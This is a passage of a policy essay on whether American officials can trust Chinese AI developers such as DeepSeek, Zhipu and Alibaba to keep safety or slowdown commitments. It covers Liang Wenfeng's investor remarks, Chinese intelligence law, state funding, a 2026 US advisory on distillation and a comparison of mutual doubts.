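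The site ifeng collected 52 of Liang Wenfeng's remarks in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* ("What did Liang Wenfeng say at the four-hour investor meeting?") (2026). He wanted DeepSeek to cut the American lead to six months, or even three, with a fraction of the computing power. He expected a later stage at which models could do everything people can, including developing more advanced AI. He also wanted DeepSeek's next model to help with the company's research, which he considered the fastest way to reach AGI. Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement would apply to this kind of work.

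One of Liang's remarks sounds a little like OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause. He said DeepSeek did not want to be any internet company's opponent and would gladly help others do better, even Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot. But he attached no safety condition, did not offer to give up DeepSeek's own pursuit of AGI, and named only Chinese companies. His reason was practical, because he thought fewer enemies would help him keep his team together.

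If the transcript is accurate, it is better evidence of DeepSeek's intentions than the commitments the company signed, although an entrepreneur raising money has reason to sound ambitious. Those intentions are likely to last. Liang led the company's first outside funding round himself and kept control of the company, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). DeepSeek is therefore less exposed than OpenAI to the type shift that Patell and Guest describe, but for Washington this means that DeepSeek will probably keep trying to catch up.

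Other Chinese developers took some precautions in 2026. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had a staged release, that Kimi had curbed offensive hacking, and that ByteDance had set up a safety department. A staged release is a meaningful step for a company that publishes its models' weights, because it can't recall the weights once they are out. Thirteen Chinese companies have also signed commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to issue #26 of the newsletter. But these steps all concern how people use a model, and a company could take them all while training its next model as fast as possible.

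### The Party, the law and public money

American distrust of these companies starts with the Chinese Communist Party. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) told senators that the Party wants "run-the-table dominance" in the most important technologies, not coexistence. He cited a Politburo session in April 2025 at which Xi told officials to "face up to the gap" and "firmly seize the initiative in AI". If catching up is Party policy, a Chinese company that promised to hold back would be promising to defy that policy. Chhabra also pointed to military-civil fusion, the doctrine under which China channels commercial AI into military and intelligence work.

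Chinese law adds to the suspicion. Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they know of it. Chinese officials have answered that Article 8 requires intelligence agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of organisations.

The law does not mention training AI and would be an odd basis for ordering a company to do it. The duty of secrecy is the greater obstacle to a pause. If an intelligence agency asked a company to help with a hidden training run, the company might not be allowed to tell a foreign inspector about it. American agencies can also order companies to keep secrets, but companies there have a better chance of challenging such orders in an independent court.

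Public money gives Beijing further influence. Singer notes that the state has a new $8.2 billion AI investment fund, and that Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report. But DeepSeek is a poor example of financial dependence because, according to The Express Tribune's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026), it refused outside capital for years before a 2026 funding round valued it at about $52 billion.

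Officials can also influence companies without giving orders. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* (2026), an observer in Shanghai describes leaders' speeches as policy guidance that companies interpret and may benefit from following. A Chinese company's promise may therefore reflect what officials want more than what its managers believe.

### The advisory on copying American models

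On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) of distillation, or training their models on the answers of American ones. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies wrote that these Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The advisory also lists which American models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

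Washington had been making this case for months. In April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he described mostly China-based actors using proxy accounts to avoid detection. According to TechRadar, the State Department also sent a cable telling its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments.

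China's Commerce Ministry called the September accusations groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation, according to ABC News. The Chinese Embassy in Washington had earlier said that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property. The US agencies concede part of the ministry's point. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes that they recognise distillation as a legitimate research technique. The dispute is therefore about whether the Chinese companies had permission and whether they hid what they were doing.

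Four of the six companies had signed the 2024 safety commitments, but the advisory does not show that they broke those commitments, which do not forbid distillation. It gives Washington a different reason to doubt the companies' promises, because if a company disguised its requests to get around an American competitor's rules, it might also disguise a training run during a pause. The strength of this inference depends on the agencies' evidence, and Beijing will point out that the agencies work for a rival government.

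One of the agencies' claims also weakens an American argument against slowing down. They wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. If so, once American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese companies could catch up with the last American models but would then have to advance by other means. Bessent's objection to a pause depends on Chinese companies being able to make rapid progress without new American models to copy. Liang seems to think they can, since he told investors that the main gap with the United States was in resources, not technical know-how.

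### Americans who gave some credit

Singer, who works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, took the December 2024 commitments seriously, partly because they resembled the Seoul text and partly because the state was involved. CAICT belongs to China's industry ministry, which also guides the alliance. Working groups in the alliance made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that later became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Singer thought the new commitments might also foreshadow regulation.

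State involvement therefore made these promises more credible to Singer, though it makes many Americans doubt that a Chinese company speaks for itself. The two reactions are consistent, because a company that merely repeats official policy tells Washington little about its own wishes but may reveal a good deal about what the government will soon require. However, the precedents concern rules on how companies use AI, and Beijing has given no similar sign that it would require companies to develop AI more slowly.

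By October 2025 Singer and his co-authors had become more cautious, writing that China had taken little substantive action on risks of global scale. They gave more credit to the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that had published a framework for managing frontier risks along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that the laboratory was studying similar risks to American and British researchers, with similar methods. It had also used testing software from Britain's AI safety institute. Clark could examine this published work, which makes it better evidence than a signed pledge, but the laboratory's tests do not bind the companies that compete with Anthropic.

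MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, believes China has been consistently willing to discuss global governance since at least 2017. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that one of China's seven most senior officials warned against unrestrained AI competition at Davos in January 2025. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations is more sceptical. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, he thinks China has little willingness to make and keep robust international commitments on AI safety. MIRI and McGuire are partly talking about different things, since a government can be eager to negotiate and still reject strict terms.

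The US government came closest to relying on Chinese companies before the September summit, when it reportedly suggested that companies in both countries police themselves. That would have required some trust in DeepSeek and Alibaba, both of which American agencies accused of disguised copying that same month. Washington has also held off blacklisting DeepSeek, but according to The Express Tribune, it did so to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, not because it trusted the company.

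### Which doubts are the same on both sides

| Reason for doubt | Beijing on American companies | Washington on Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the promise | Vague conditions that the company judges for itself | No promise to slow down or stop |
| The state | Washington can cut off sales and may oppose a pause | The Party sets priorities, and the law requires help with intelligence work |
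| Self-interest | A pause would preserve the leader's advantage | A pause would let the follower catch up |
| Record | Google and Anthropic dropped or weakened promises | Seoul signatories published no frameworks, and agencies allege disguised copying |
| What outsiders can check | Evaluators inside Anthropic, whose evidence the company can redact | Published model weights, but mostly anonymous state test results |

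Xiao Qian suspected that Anthropic wanted to protect its lead. If a Chinese company proposed a pause, an American official would suspect it of wanting time to catch up. Each suspicion follows from the company's position in the race, so if a Chinese company took the lead, the two governments would probably swap arguments.

Each government also sees the other's companies as arms of the state, and Beijing could cite Chhabra's testimony as evidence. He criticised China for channelling commercial AI to its military, but also said it was critical for the US government to bring the best capabilities of all American frontier laboratories to the Department of War. He told senators that AI companies have a responsibility to put America's national security first, a statement that would confirm American suspicions if a Chinese company made it about China.

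The resemblance is limited because American companies can resist their government more openly. Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court, and a foreign analyst could read the rulings. If Beijing overruled a Chinese company that wanted to slow down, the public might never hear of it. Washington therefore cannot assume that Chinese companies and officials agree just because it sees no disputes between them.

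The same concentration of power could make a Chinese pause easier to carry out. The US government may lack the legal means to make every American company stop training, and its leaders have refused to try. Beijing has more ways to make its developers comply, and it recently added export controls on AI. If Washington wanted China to slow down, it would gain more from a commitment by the Chinese government than from one by DeepSeek. American companies' promises matter more than Chinese companies' promises because American companies have more freedom to act on them.

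Chinese companies are easier to check than American ones in only one respect, their open weights. Anyone can download a published DeepSeek model and test it without the company's permission, whereas METR had to negotiate for access to Anthropic. Liang told investors that DeepSeek publishes the same models it runs for customers and keeps no better version. American evaluators could use these models to measure how far behind DeepSeek is, and a long gap between releases might suggest that it had slowed down. But they could not test a model that DeepSeek was still training, which is what a promise to slow down would cover.
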